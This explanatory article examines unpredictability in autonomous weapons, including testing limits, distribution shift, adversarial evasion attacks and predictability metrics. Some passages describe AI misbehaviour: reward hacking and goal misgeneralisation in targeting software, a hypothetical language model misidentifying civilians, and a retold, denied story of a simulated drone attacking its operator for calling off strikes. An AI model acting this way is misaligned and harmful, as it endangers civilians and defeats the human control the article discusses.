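# Technical, operational and outcome unpredictability in weapon systems

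## What does it mean to call a weapon unpredictable?

A weapon system is unpredictable to the extent that the people who field it cannot tell beforehand how well it will work, what it will do or what harm will follow. Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, since shells fall short and fuses fail. The word became a diplomatic term in the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human intervention. States began to discuss these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and speakers have called them unpredictable for different reasons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability.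 Technical unpredictability concerns whether a system will perform as it did in testing, operational unpredictability concerns its individual actions after activation, and outcome unpredictability concerns the effects of using it.

### The weapons and the law

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most commonly cited one is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses much the same test, which does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that a very simple weapon can be highly autonomous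 in its targeting, and most autonomous weapons then in service ran on plain rule-based software. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 49 existing systems that meet the ICRC's definition. Autonomous weapons include air defences that shoot down incoming rockets and some munitions that home in on radar signals.

Such a weapon uses a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target. The profile is a radio signature for an anti-radar munition and may be the sound of a submarine for a sea mine. So even when the weapon works perfectly, the person who launches it does not choose, and may never know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

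International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. The rule of distinction requires them to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, civilian objects or fighters who are *hors de combat* (wounded or surrendering). The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to take feasible care to spare civilians, and to call off or interrupt an attack once they learn that its target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct a legal review of whether their forces could lawfully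 use a new weapon. Human control, a phrase from the Geneva debate, is the ability of commanders and operators to judge, limit and stop a weapon's use of force.

Much of this law concerns the future. The proportionality rule compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage anticipated, and a commander with no idea what the attack will do can't estimate either. That is why lawyers adopted the word "unpredictable", which engineers had mostly not used.

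### Reliability and understandability

Engineers used to rely on the standard of reliability, which is how seldom a system fails. They can measure it through tests and experience in the field, and for a mechanical weapon that measure is often most of what a user needs. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the Geneva talks, the American ethicist of technology Wendell Wallach (2016) argued that predictability needed to be defined only because reliability was no longer a sufficient standard for increasingly autonomous computers and robots.

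Holland Michel separates reliability from predictability because a system that rarely fails may still fail in ways that nobody could foresee. Suppose a recognition program misclassifies one vehicle in a thousand. If the errors are all tanks that it misses in heavy rain, the program has a known failure mode (a particular way of going wrong), and a commander can keep the weapon on the ground when it rains. If the misclassified vehicle might be a tractor, an ambulance or one of the commander's own tanks, the reliability figure is the same but much less useful to the commander.

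An unreliable weapon can also be predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary of terms for autonomous systems, distinguishes predictability from reliability because failure can be predictable. For example, an old stock of shells with a steady share of duds is unreliable, but a gunner who knows that share can fire a few extra to compensate.

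Understandability is the degree to which a given person can grasp how and why a system acts as it does. Holland Michel starts from two common demands on artificial intelligence, that it should do what people expect and that it should do so for intelligible reasons. Understandability concerns only the second. The campaign group Article 36 argues that users who do not sufficiently understand a system lose the ability to predict it, although its director, Richard Moyes, preferred not to define the two terms technically when asked to explain them. The argument is sound as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions in both directions. Anyone can understand how a pressure plate works without being able to predict who will step on it, and a crew may learn from long use what a system will do in familiar conditions without being able to explain why. Understandability also varies from one person to the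 next, so the soldier who launches a program may not understand it even if it is clear to the engineer who wrote it.

### One word, several meanings

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on a meeting of experts held in Versoix, near Geneva, in March 2016. One speaker called predictability the key question for compliance with the law. The report explains the term as "knowledge of how the machine will function in a given context". This definition does not mention effects on people, but the discussion went well beyond it. One speaker, discussing performance, said that designers always build an autonomous weapon around a model of its environment, and that the weapon will function unpredictably outside that environment or after an unforeseen change in it. Another, discussing the weapon's actions, warned that a commander who does not know when, how and where an adaptive machine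 will attack cannot carry out his legal duties. A third example was a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom to choose its route, which could do civilian damage by driving through a village. The concern in that case is about the consequences of the robot's movement, not of its attack.

A month later the ICRC (2016) submitted its own views to the CCW meeting of experts, with an emphasis on effects. It equated the foreseeable effects of a weapon with "the predictability of the outcomes of using the weapon". Neither 2016 document gives a single definition that covers both the machine and its effects; both use the word sometimes for one and sometimes for the other. The April paper did make clear that predictability depends on the setting as well as the weapon. A stationary missile-defence system may be predictable enough for its operator to answer for it if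 it has one task, a limited type of target and uncluttered surroundings, and operates only briefly. The ICRC thought that the conclusion might be very different for a weapon that moves over a wide area, has several tasks and meets different types of target in cluttered surroundings. A claim that a weapon is unpredictable is therefore incomplete without the conditions of use.

At the same round of talks, Wallach argued instead that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable. Everything else has a degree of predictability, which can in theory be expressed as a probability. For a weapon, this is the probability that, within the task limits of its design, "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result". He also used the standard formula for risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so two systems equally likely to misbehave pose very different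 risks if one carries a machine gun and the other can launch a ballistic missile. He added that learning software may make a system more accurate at certain tasks while making its overall performance harder to foresee. From this he concluded that states should adopt a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions.

The probability is attractive because one could measure and compare it, but it is also the weakest part of the definition. Wallach regarded autonomous weapons as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably and can show behaviour that is hard or impossible to explain. Among the reasons such systems fail, he listed human error, design flaws, misjudged odds of rare events, and what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", disasters in which nobody does anything wrong. He also listed "black swans", improbable and grave events that nobody had recognised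 as possible. Engineers cannot estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of, so the qualifier "in theory" in his definition is important. The definition also assumes that a system that behaves as anticipated will produce the intended result, which the example of the robot in the village shows to be false.

Three years later, in a statement to the Geneva talks of March 2019, the ICRC (2019) gave its own definition of predictability: knowledge of how an autonomous weapon will function in the circumstances of its use "and the effects that will result". It defined reliability as knowledge of how consistently the machine will function as intended. A humanitarian organisation has good reason to include effects, because the law protects people and a commander who knows only how the weapon works cannot say what will happen to them. The ICRC acknowledged that the level of predictability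 the law requires is hard to quantify, and it asked states for their views.

In the statement, the ICRC also treated unpredictability both as a matter of degree that affects all autonomous weapons and as a category that includes only some of them. It said that all autonomous weapons raise concerns about unpredictability because their users are, to varying degrees, uncertain about the location, timing or nature of the attack. It then said that a weapon "unpredictable by design", for example one whose software can set its own goals or go on learning after deployment, would be unlawful by its nature. The ICRC's later proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons relies on the category.

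In August 2019 the ICRC divided its definition of predictability in two, crediting a 2017 article by its adviser Neil Davison. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowledge of the process by which a system functions and carries out a task, and in the broad sense it is knowledge of the outcome. A good anti-personnel landmine always detonates when something above a certain weight presses on it, so it is reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, but nobody knows who or what will tread on it, or when. The resulting indiscriminate harm led states to prohibit these mines by treaty in 1997. An anti-radar munition that circles until it picks up a signal is a more modern example. It may detect and attack the right type of radar every time, but its user does not know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

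That last sentence contains two kinds of ignorance, and the ICRC's broad sense covers both. One concerns the weapon's action, namely which radar the munition will attack, and the other concerns the place, namely whether a family lives next to the radar. A commander might resolve the second by sending someone to look, without learning anything more about the weapon.

### The three definitions

UNIDIR published Holland Michel's study on 22 September 2020, the same week government experts were meeting in Geneva on this subject. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said that after six years of talks there was still "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. The study recommends a common taxonomy and contributes to one by dividing unpredictability into kinds.

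Holland Michel defines technical unpredictability as the degree to which a system's performance may differ from its performance in testing, in earlier use or, for a machine-learning system, on its training data. Operational unpredictability is the degree to which people cannot anticipate the system's individual actions, because those actions depend on what it encounters once deployed. Outcome unpredictability is the degree to which people cannot foresee the effects of using the weapon, and it results from the other two combined.

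Under these definitions, the landmine is technically predictable but operationally unpredictable, and its effects are unpredictable mainly for the second reason. For the anti-radar munition, which radar it strikes, where and when are matters of operational predictability, while what happens to those nearby is a matter of outcome predictability. The ICRC's narrow sense of predictability, knowledge of the process by which a system functions, has no exact counterpart in this scheme. It falls partly under technical predictability and partly under understandability, which Holland Michel treats as a separate property. Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* still combined the technical and operational kinds in a single entry, which explained predictability as accuracy in relation to training data and, "in other words", as whether people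 can anticipate the system's behaviour.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difference, a commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles while it searches, to find armoured vehicles in an area of 100 km². It can fly for two hours. Its software compares sensor data with a target profile for armoured vehicles, and when it finds a match, the drone dives and explodes without anyone confirming the target first. The flight time is realistic. The ICRC's 2016 report mentions the TARES, which has a range of 200 km, a flight time of four hours and a 20 kg warhead, and the much smaller Hero 30, which flies for half an hour with a 0.5 kg warhead. Unlike the hypothetical munition, both kept a human operator in the decision to attack.

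The technical question about this munition is whether its software will recognise armoured vehicles on this terrain as well as it did in trials. The operational question is which vehicle it will attack, and where in the 100 km² and when in the two hours it will do so. The outcome question is what the explosion will destroy and whom it will hurt besides the vehicle's crew.

A weapon that works exactly as it did in trials can still be operationally unpredictable and have unpredictable outcomes. Suppose there are two tanks in the area, one under trees far from any house and the other beside a clinic. Both match the munition's target profile, and it may strike either one, depending on which comes into its sensors' view first. If it strikes the tank beside the clinic, it may also kill patients.

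## Why might a weapon not perform as it did in testing?

The munition in that example worked as it had in trials, but users cannot take this for granted. Testers run a weapon in some conditions and infer from the results how it will perform in others. Technical unpredictability arises wherever that inference may fail. Arms makers have always relied on this kind of inference. A factory, for example, fires a few shells from each batch and judges the rest by them. This works because the shells in a batch are nearly identical, and because damp or cold degrades them gradually, for reasons chemists understand. Software that recognises targets is harder to judge from a sample of tests, mainly because engineers train it instead of writing it.

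### Rules that nobody wrote

An anti-radar munition can follow written rules. Its programmers list the frequencies and pulse patterns of hostile radars, and the munition attacks the source of any signal within those limits. A tester can read the list and try a signal on either side of each limit.

Programmers cannot write a comparable list for the look of a tank, which changes with angle, mud, light and cover, so they use machine learning. They feed a model thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, explains that such a model's behaviour emerges from patterns in its training data and not from predefined rules. Testers therefore have no list of conditions to work through. They can only present images, record the outputs and assume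 that the model treats similar images similarly. There are about 10^24,000 possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. Nearly all of them are noise, but a battlefield could still produce far more images than anyone could test.

The model may also have learned something other than what its designers intended. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Podar and Colijn, 2025) lists two versions of this problem, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. In goal misgeneralisation, it pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. If every tank in the munition's training data had a hot engine, the software might have learned to find hot engines. It would pass any trial that used tanks with their engines running, but might later attack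 a bus because its engine was hot.

Thilo Stadelmann, a computer scientist in Zurich, describes these models as probability functions that output the likeliest answer given the training data. He argues that they can match people's performance on average while making errors that look nonsensical to a person but are predictable from how the models work. This predictability applies only to errors in general, so a commander still cannot tell which vehicle the software will misidentify. The commander also cannot rely on the software to signal when it may be wrong, since Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) warn that such models can behave confidently even when they are wrong.

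The most direct remedy is to use written rules where the target has a simple enough signature. Engineers can also choose a model whose reasoning people can follow, or add a tool that explains an opaque model's answers. Kwik doubts that either measure fully solves the problem, because some tasks need opaque models and an explanation may be incorrect or misleading.

### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting decline in performance a critical weakness of machine learning, in healthcare and finance as well as in war.

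A shift in environment can make a test result misleading even when the software hasn't changed. Suppose the munition's makers run 95% of their trials in woodland, where it identifies vehicles correctly 99.5% of the time, and 5% in desert, where it does so 89.5% of the time. The overall score is 99%, but an army using the munition in a desert war would see an error rate of 10.5% instead of 1%. The army could find the desert figure in the trial records, but the records would have no figure for a city or a snowfield, where the munition was never tested.

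*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which engineers train a model on many landscapes but check it only in temperate Europe, and keep tuning it until it does well there. The tuning fits the model to temperate Europe, so it performs worse in the other landscapes even though the training data included them. This is a familiar problem with test sets, which stop being independent tests when engineers consult them repeatedly while adjusting a model.

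Problems with data can also make a weapon perform differently than it did in testing. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data and a mismatch between development and deployment. They conclude that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against everything it might encounter in a complex environment. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* relays two of Holland Michel's examples. In one, a speck of dust on a sensor leads the software, in a certain light, to classify a civilian object as military. In the other, a weapon trained on Russian uniforms is less reliable against Chinese ones.

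Testers can reduce the effect of a shift by testing in a wider range of conditions, and commanders can reduce it by restricting how the weapon is used. *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) recommends both testing from "cradle to grave" and gradual fielding within clearly defined operational envelopes, which limit the conditions in which forces may use the weapon. Operators of civilian machines can also simplify the surroundings, as road authorities do for self-driving cars with clear signs. Kwik points out that battlefields rarely allow this, although some settings, such as the open sea below the surface, are already less cluttered.

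### Triggers that no human would guess

An officer can easily tell a desert from a forest, but some failures occur in scenes that look ordinary to people, so nobody thinks to test for them. In a well-known demonstration from the late 2010s, Robert Geirhos and colleagues overlaid the grey texture of elephant skin on a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers labelled the result an elephant, while people still saw a cat. The classifiers relied on surface texture, whereas people rely on outline. In normal photographs the texture and outline belong to the same animal, so testing on them could not have shown which one the software was using.

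In a hypothetical military case from Kwik, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a regional clothing pattern, seen from one particular angle, triggers a false identification. The testers had included regional clothing in their trials, but not that pattern at that angle. Testers could easily miss such a failure. In an invented example with 20 patterns, 12 angles, 6 kinds of light and 5 backgrounds, there are 7,200 combinations. If only one triggers the failure, testers who try 300 different combinations at random have a 96% chance of missing it.

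UNIDIR (2021) calls such failures "known unknowns", because people can be sure that they will happen but can't predict what they will be. Holland Michel, who wrote the institute's study of them, said that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This fairly describes a learning-based system used for a long time in varied surroundings, but it is too strong for some autonomous weapons, such as a missile defence system that runs on written rules for a few minutes over open water.

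Broader testing reveals some of these triggers. To deal with the rest, Kwik proposes that armed forces learn from each failure. In the drone case, several platoons had similar incidents, and a prompt report from the first could have warned the others. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly suggests that governments consider common standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI (CNAS, 2024). Learning from failures depends on someone noticing the error, which is difficult when a munition destroys itself in enemy territory and its users may never learn what it hit.

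### Enemies who choose the input

A weapon may perform differently in war because an enemy helps to choose the conditions, which in a trial vary more or less by chance. Soldiers have long used camouflage and decoys. Against a weapon that uses a learned classifier, they can also try an evasion attack, which means crafting an input so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can compute which small changes to an image most raise the score of the wrong label, then paint or print those changes on a vehicle. The result may look like meaningless blotches to a person.

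Such an attack can make a failure common in use even if it was rare in testing. Suppose a certain pattern of blotches causes the software to fail but would occur naturally only once in a million flights. No realistic trial would include it, and it would hardly matter if it occurred by chance. But once an enemy has found the pattern and painted it on every tank, it will appear on every flight. Kwik notes that the attacker also has the easier job, because one weakness is enough, while the defender has to know about a weakness to close it.

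Engineers can train a model on examples of known attacks, which makes similar attacks harder to carry out. They can also add a different kind of sensor, so that an enemy has to deceive both. Neither measure gives complete security, and Spazian and colleagues caution that redundancy may make a system more complex or weaken the operator's oversight of it.

### Systems that change after the test

Engineers can let a model go on adjusting its weights in the field, using what its sensors record there. This is online learning, and it is how spam filters keep up with new tricks. A military user might want it for the same reason. The drawback is that the software in use is no longer the software that the testers examined, and its users cannot easily tell when or how it has changed. Kwik considers the worry often overstated, since a change in a few weights does not fundamentally alter a model's behaviour,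 but he accepts that many small changes can add up. (What they do to a completed legal review is a separate problem.)

Freezing the model before deployment keeps every copy as it was tested, which reduces one cause of technical unpredictability. It also leaves the weapon more exposed to distribution shift, because a frozen model cannot adapt when the enemy repaints its vehicles. If the model is replaced from time to time, the people who rely on the system may not understand how an update has changed it, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. A sensible compromise is to gather data in the field, retrain the model at a base and test the new version before anyone uses it. This is slower than online learning, and the testers have to start again with each version.

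Kwik reports that the outputs of large models, including the language models behind chatbots, can show "sharp and unpredictable changes" as developers increase the models' size, data and training time. He takes the phrase from a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who themselves argued that much of the apparent sharpness comes from the way researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as done only if every step is right. If accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Researchers can follow the smoother improvement by tracking single steps, but an army needs the whole task to succeed and may find that test results for one version are a poor guide to the next.

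A large model can also change its behaviour abruptly without any new version, in response to a small change in its input. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers use a language model to help them analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their requests urgently. The model has picked up from its training that urgent wording calls for speed over accuracy, and it begins to misidentify civilians as targets. The testers, who were not under fire, had worded their requests calmly. Simulating stress in the trials might have revealed the problem, but testers who know that they are in a simulation may still write differently. (Kwik uses the same term, emergent behaviour, for swarms, where the difficulty lies in how many machines interact.)

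### What three hundred clean trials prove

Testers can quantify some of this uncertainty. Suppose they run 300 trials of the loitering munition described earlier, each a complete two-hour flight over a test range with a recorder in place of the warhead. A trial fails if the munition dives at anything other than an armoured vehicle, and none of the 300 fails.

If a munition's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 test flights without a wrongful attack is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish this. An army that launched 1,000 of these munitions could see ten wrongful attacks, which would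 be consistent with the perfect test record.

Tighter bounds quickly become expensive, especially if a single flight goes wrong.

| Upper bound wanted | Flights needed with no failure | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

For a bound of 0.01%, testers would need 60,000 flight hours, or nearly seven years of continuous flying by one aircraft. They can run that many flights in a simulator, but the bound then applies to the simulation, and they still have to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

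The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent. If the 300 flights are really 30 passes over each of ten scenes, and the software always gives the same answer for the same scene, the testers have only ten independent results and the upper bound rises to 26%. A bound for all conditions together also does not hold for each condition separately. If only 15 of the 300 flights took place in rain, the bound for rain is 18%.

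The most serious limitation is that the bound covers only conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose 5% of flights in a war meet a kind of dust storm that never occurred on the range. The clean record is consistent with failure on all of those flights, so the overall failure rate could be almost 6%. If an enemy is crafting the inputs, no bound from random trials applies, because the enemy does not choose them at random. Once engineers change the software, the earlier flights are evidence only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

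How low the bound should be is a judgement about risks and requirements, not a statistical question. The US National Academies, in advice to the Air Force on testing AI, concluded that the amount of testing needed depends on the urgency, the risks and the user's requirements, and that the user does as much as anyone to define what is enough. A bound of 1% might be acceptable to the user of a decoy, but probably not to someone who has to send an armed munition over a town.

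### Measuring predictability

Even a well-established failure rate is an average over many flights, while a commander has to decide about a single flight. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by Lexin Zhou and others, defines predictability in terms that fit that decision: what someone is trying to predict, who is predicting it, and how large their error is.

A forecaster predicts a validity indicator, the paper's term for a measurable outcome such as success or safety. For the munition, this might be whether it will attack only armoured vehicles on tonight's flight. A forecaster can predict that without knowing which vehicle the munition will attack or when, so with this indicator the definition covers technical but not operational unpredictability.

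The forecaster may be a person, the system itself (through its own estimate of confidence) or a separate program, called an assessor, that engineers train on past test results. Each forecaster assigns a probability to success. The error is the gap between that probability and what happens, and a common measure of it is the Brier score: the square of the difference, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a flight that succeeds scores 0.04, and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better. In its simplest form, the paper's definition of unpredictability is

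Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

A system's unpredictability is the average error of the best available forecaster. Here i is the task with its conditions, s is the system and u is the user. V is the validity indicator and v is its actual value. F is the set of forecasters available with a given amount of data and computing, p̂ is one forecaster's probability, and S is the scoring rule. E is the average over the situations that arise.

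So unpredictability depends partly on who is forecasting. A failure that looks random to a soldier may be easy to foresee for an engineer with the test logs. There may also be a limit to how well anyone can forecast. Even someone who knows that a biased coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time can do no better than an average Brier score of 0.21. This definition also differs from Wallach's because it counts a weapon that never works as perfectly predictable, while his measure gives it a score of zero.

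The paper describes six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A does worse on more winding roads and car B does worse in thicker fog, so a forecaster needs to know only one condition to predict how either will perform. Predicting the performance of C or D requires knowing both conditions. The performance of E and F has no simple relationship to either condition. A buyer who looked only at the average would think all six cars were equally good.

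A mediocre system can be more predictable than a better one. Suppose it rains on 20% of flights, and one version of the munition's software fails whenever it rains but never otherwise. A rival version fails on only 10% of flights, but nobody can find a pattern in its failures. A forecaster with a weather report would score a perfect 0 on the first version and at best 0.09 on the rival. A commander could avoid all of the first version's failures by grounding it in wet weather and still use it on the other 80% of flights, but one in ten of the rival's flights would fail whatever the commander did. Although the first version fails more often, it has the more useful validity envelope, the paper's term for the conditions in which a system will predictably work.

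As a weapon becomes more reliable, its remaining failures may become harder to predict, because engineers tend to fix the failures whose pattern they can see and are left with the ones they cannot explain. This is not a general law, since greater accuracy also reduces unpredictability, and a system that never fails is perfectly predictable. A simple system can be unpredictable too. A munition that treated every vehicle as a tank would be easy to understand, but to predict whether its next attack would be wrongful, someone would have to know which vehicles are tanks, which is the problem the software was meant to solve.

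In one of two 2022 experiments the paper describes, Burnell and colleagues used results from the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which software agents navigate virtual spaces to reach rewards. They tried to forecast whether each agent would succeed at each task. Forecasts based on the average success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). Using each agent's own average reduced the score to 0.176, and a model that used the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position reduced it to 0.154. One agent, Sparklemotion, was more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much less predictable, so the trade-off between quality and predictability also occurs outside invented examples.

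The other experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, tested four sizes of the language model GPT-3 on cleaning up messy data. Average accuracy rose from 52% for the smallest model to 69% for the largest. The largest model was also more predictable, as the Brier score of a separate assessor improved from 0.144 to 0.125. Much of that improvement came from the larger model being right more often, which left less uncertainty about its results. Forecasts based only on each model's average accuracy would have scored about 0.249 and 0.214, and the assessor cut that error by some 42% in both cases.

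The researchers then discarded every task for which the assessor put the chance of success below 1%. This removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers, raising the share of correct answers from 55% to 69%. That improvement is valuable in office work, but nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong. The figures cannot be applied to a weapon, because GPT-3 is several generations old and tidying data is harmless work. They do show that an assessor can predict some of a model's failures and still miss many others.

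People may not be the best judges of when a system will fail. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues found that language models do worse on questions that people consider hard. That pattern should help users decide when to distrust an answer, but users made poor use of it when they tried to spot errors. In the GPT-3 experiment, the model's own confidence was a better predictor than the assessor, but later training on human preferences can make such estimates much less accurate. Assessors are trained on past tests, so a distribution shift that makes the weapon's software less reliable may also make the assessor less reliable.

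### Are frontier models reliable enough?

In 2026 the reliability of AI in weapons became part of a public dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic supplied the department with its models but would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

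OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War within days. OpenAI (2026) listed the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons as one of its red lines. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The company would run its models only in the cloud and not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone), where they might be used in autonomous lethal weapons. This arrangement keeps the model off the munition but does not show how often the model would err if it ran there.

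This description of the department's position relies mostly on Amodei's account. He wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use", and that it had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, also reported that military officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to make the company comply. Such a demand concerns who decides how a model is used, so an official could make it and still agree with Amodei that the models are not ready.

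Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other advanced software that needs continuous updating. If Shanahan is right, the Pentagon would have trouble establishing whether Amodei is right.

Amodei knows the models well and had little commercial reason to make his statement, since it put his company's government business at risk. But he gave no failure rate and named no task, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He was also talking about frontier models, which are large general-purpose systems. The software in a loitering munition is usually a small classifier that does one job, and he did not address how reliable those classifiers are. General-purpose models are more likely to influence an attack indirectly,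 by advising the people who choose the targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one such product, Scale AI's Defense Llama, as already demonstrated for command and targeting work.

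## Why can a weapon's individual actions not be foreseen?

Even with more reliable software, a commander could not foresee which vehicle a loitering munition will attack. This is operational unpredictability, which Holland Michel illustrates with a drone sent into a cave. Even if the drone works perfectly, nobody can list its movements in advance, because they depend on the shape of the cave, which the operators have never seen.

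This can happen even when the drone's software is deterministic and easy to understand. Suppose its only rule is to take the wider passage at every fork. If it will pass ten forks with two branches each, there are 1,024 possible routes, and the rule selects exactly one. Anyone with a map of the cave could trace that route. The operator understands the rule completely but has no map, and so cannot say whether the drone will turn left or right at the first fork.

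*Exploring Qld caves autonomously with our robot fleet*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a similar exercise in which three tracked robots and two drones searched a cave for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mobile phones. The human supervisors did not know where the objects were. Navinda Kottege, a member of the team, said that the robots' control system was often more accurate than the operators at judging which ground was passable, and that the operator learned to let the vehicles work independently. The operator trusted the robots because they coped well with the ground, and did not need to know their routes beforehand.

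A cave can also expose an ordinary design fault. According to *Can Unmanned Aerial Systems Find Their Own Way in Caves?*, the exploration software on early drones from the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), an American engineering organisation, did not allow enough for how much ceiling height can vary in a natural cave. This is a case of technical unpredictability, and engineers can correct the fault. A corrected drone would fly better in the next cave, but its operators still would not know its route in advance.

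### Why some of it is unavoidable

Holland Michel regards some operational unpredictability as unavoidable in autonomous systems. People make a machine autonomous so that it can respond to things they do not know when they launch it. Autonomy would be unnecessary if they had a map of the cave and could program the drone's route, or if they knew exactly where the enemy's tanks were and could send a missile to those coordinates.

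Some weapons are autonomous because their operators don't know in advance what they will find, as with machines that search for targets, but there are other reasons for autonomy. A ship's crew lets a gun fire by itself at incoming missiles because people react too slowly, and a drone may steer itself towards a tank that its pilot has already picked in case jamming cuts the radio link. In both cases, the operators may know nearly everything that matters except the exact moment of impact. Unpredictability is therefore rarely zero, but it may be small. CNA (2017), an American research organisation, criticised the Department of Defense for underappreciating the "fundamental unpredictability of autonomous systems". The phrase is misleading if it is taken to mean that all such systems are equally unpredictable.

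Operators can also predict the limits of a weapon's actions when they cannot list the actions themselves. A cave drone with a 20-minute battery will not be flying an hour later, whichever passages it takes.

In the narrow sense, operational unpredictability concerns which actions a system will take in given circumstances. The broad sense also covers what those circumstances will be. The ICRC distinguishes narrow and broad predictability too, but its broad sense extends to the outcome. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes Holland Michel as saying that it is hard to anticipate what a system will encounter, and that it may also be hard to anticipate how the system will respond, especially if it learned its behaviour from data.

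These two kinds of unpredictability have different remedies. An anti-radar munition with written rules responds to a given signal in a known way, so its user mainly lacks information about which radars will transmit, and reconnaissance could supply some of it. The user of a weapon with a learned image classifier may have a photograph of every vehicle in the area and still be unsure which ones the software will treat as targets. Testing or simpler software might reduce that uncertainty, but reconnaissance does not.

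### What the weapon has to do, and where

A weapon's actions are harder to anticipate when its task leaves more choices open. A munition that flies to fixed coordinates has almost none to make, while one that searches for armoured vehicles has to choose a path, classify the objects it passes and select one to attack.

The range of permitted targets is part of the task. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observe that older autonomous weapons often had one type of target, such as incoming projectiles, while newer ones may carry a database of many. If the user leaves all of them active, the weapon might attack many kinds of object. Some weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes, which involve less choice and less thought. The breadth of each target profile also matters.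 Few objects emit the signal of an air-defence radar, but many weigh more than 10 kg, Kayser and Pletsch's example of a landmine's trigger.

Kayser and Pletsch also retell a story about a simulated drone that had orders to destroy air defences and "killed" its operator for calling off attacks. The US Air Force denied that the test ever took place. Kayser and Pletsch reply that the important point is that it could have happened, but a test that its supposed organisers deny running is poor evidence of how real weapons behave.

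Clutter is everything around a target that the weapon has to tell apart from it. The software has to classify each additional object and might attack it. There may be hardly any such objects over the open sea, while a town has thousands. Clutter can also affect whether an object that the software recognises correctly should be attacked. In an example from Kayser and Pletsch, civilians are looking for scrap metal on a destroyed tank. The wreck still looks like a tank, but the people who approved tanks as targets did not have this situation in mind.

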